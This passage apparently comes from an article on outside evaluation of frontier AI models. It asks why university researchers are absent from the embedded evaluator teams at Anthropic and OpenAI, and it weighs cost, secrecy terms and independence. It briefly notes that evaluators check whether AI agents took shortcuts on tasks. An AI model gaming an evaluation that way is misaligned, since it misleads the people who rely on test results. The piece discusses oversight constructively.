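None of this shows that an evaluator's finding has changed whether a lab released a model. The labs have fixed faults in their monitoring, which is useful and fairly easy. A finding that required delaying a release by several months would be a much harder test of whether they act on what evaluators tell them.

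### The missing universities

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a university group among its embedded evaluators, although academics helped develop many of the evaluation methods. Cost is part of the reason. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, whose group at Princeton has studied agent evaluation for about three years, note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing a single agent on one benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting the cost of paying engineers to set up and maintain the tests. Evaluators also have to examine everything an agent did, not just its final answer, to see whether it took shortcuts.

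Credits and office space would solve only some of this. A doctoral student needs to publish, and may not want to spend four months on a report whose evidence a company can redact. Professors have classes to teach. Rules like those at Anthropic, where METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues, would be awkward in a department where people discuss their research with each other. A university's lawyers might also take so long to agree the terms that the lab has already replaced the model.

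The labs have their own reasons to prefer METR and Apollo, since they have worked with both before and a dedicated evaluator can send experienced people quickly. But familiarity can be a drawback in an examiner. An evaluation nonprofit's staff may need another invitation from the lab to keep their jobs, whereas a tenured professor doesn't. A professor could also bring knowledge of medicine or law that the evaluators lack.

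Academics could join particular projects without setting up an audit firm. Greenblatt, who was at a nonprofit, did something similar in 2024 when he became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models for a research project. A professor on leave could do the same, or spend a year with METR's team. The Meta studies show that academics can work with a company for years and still publish results that hold up. They also show that, before starting, academics should settle who controls the data.
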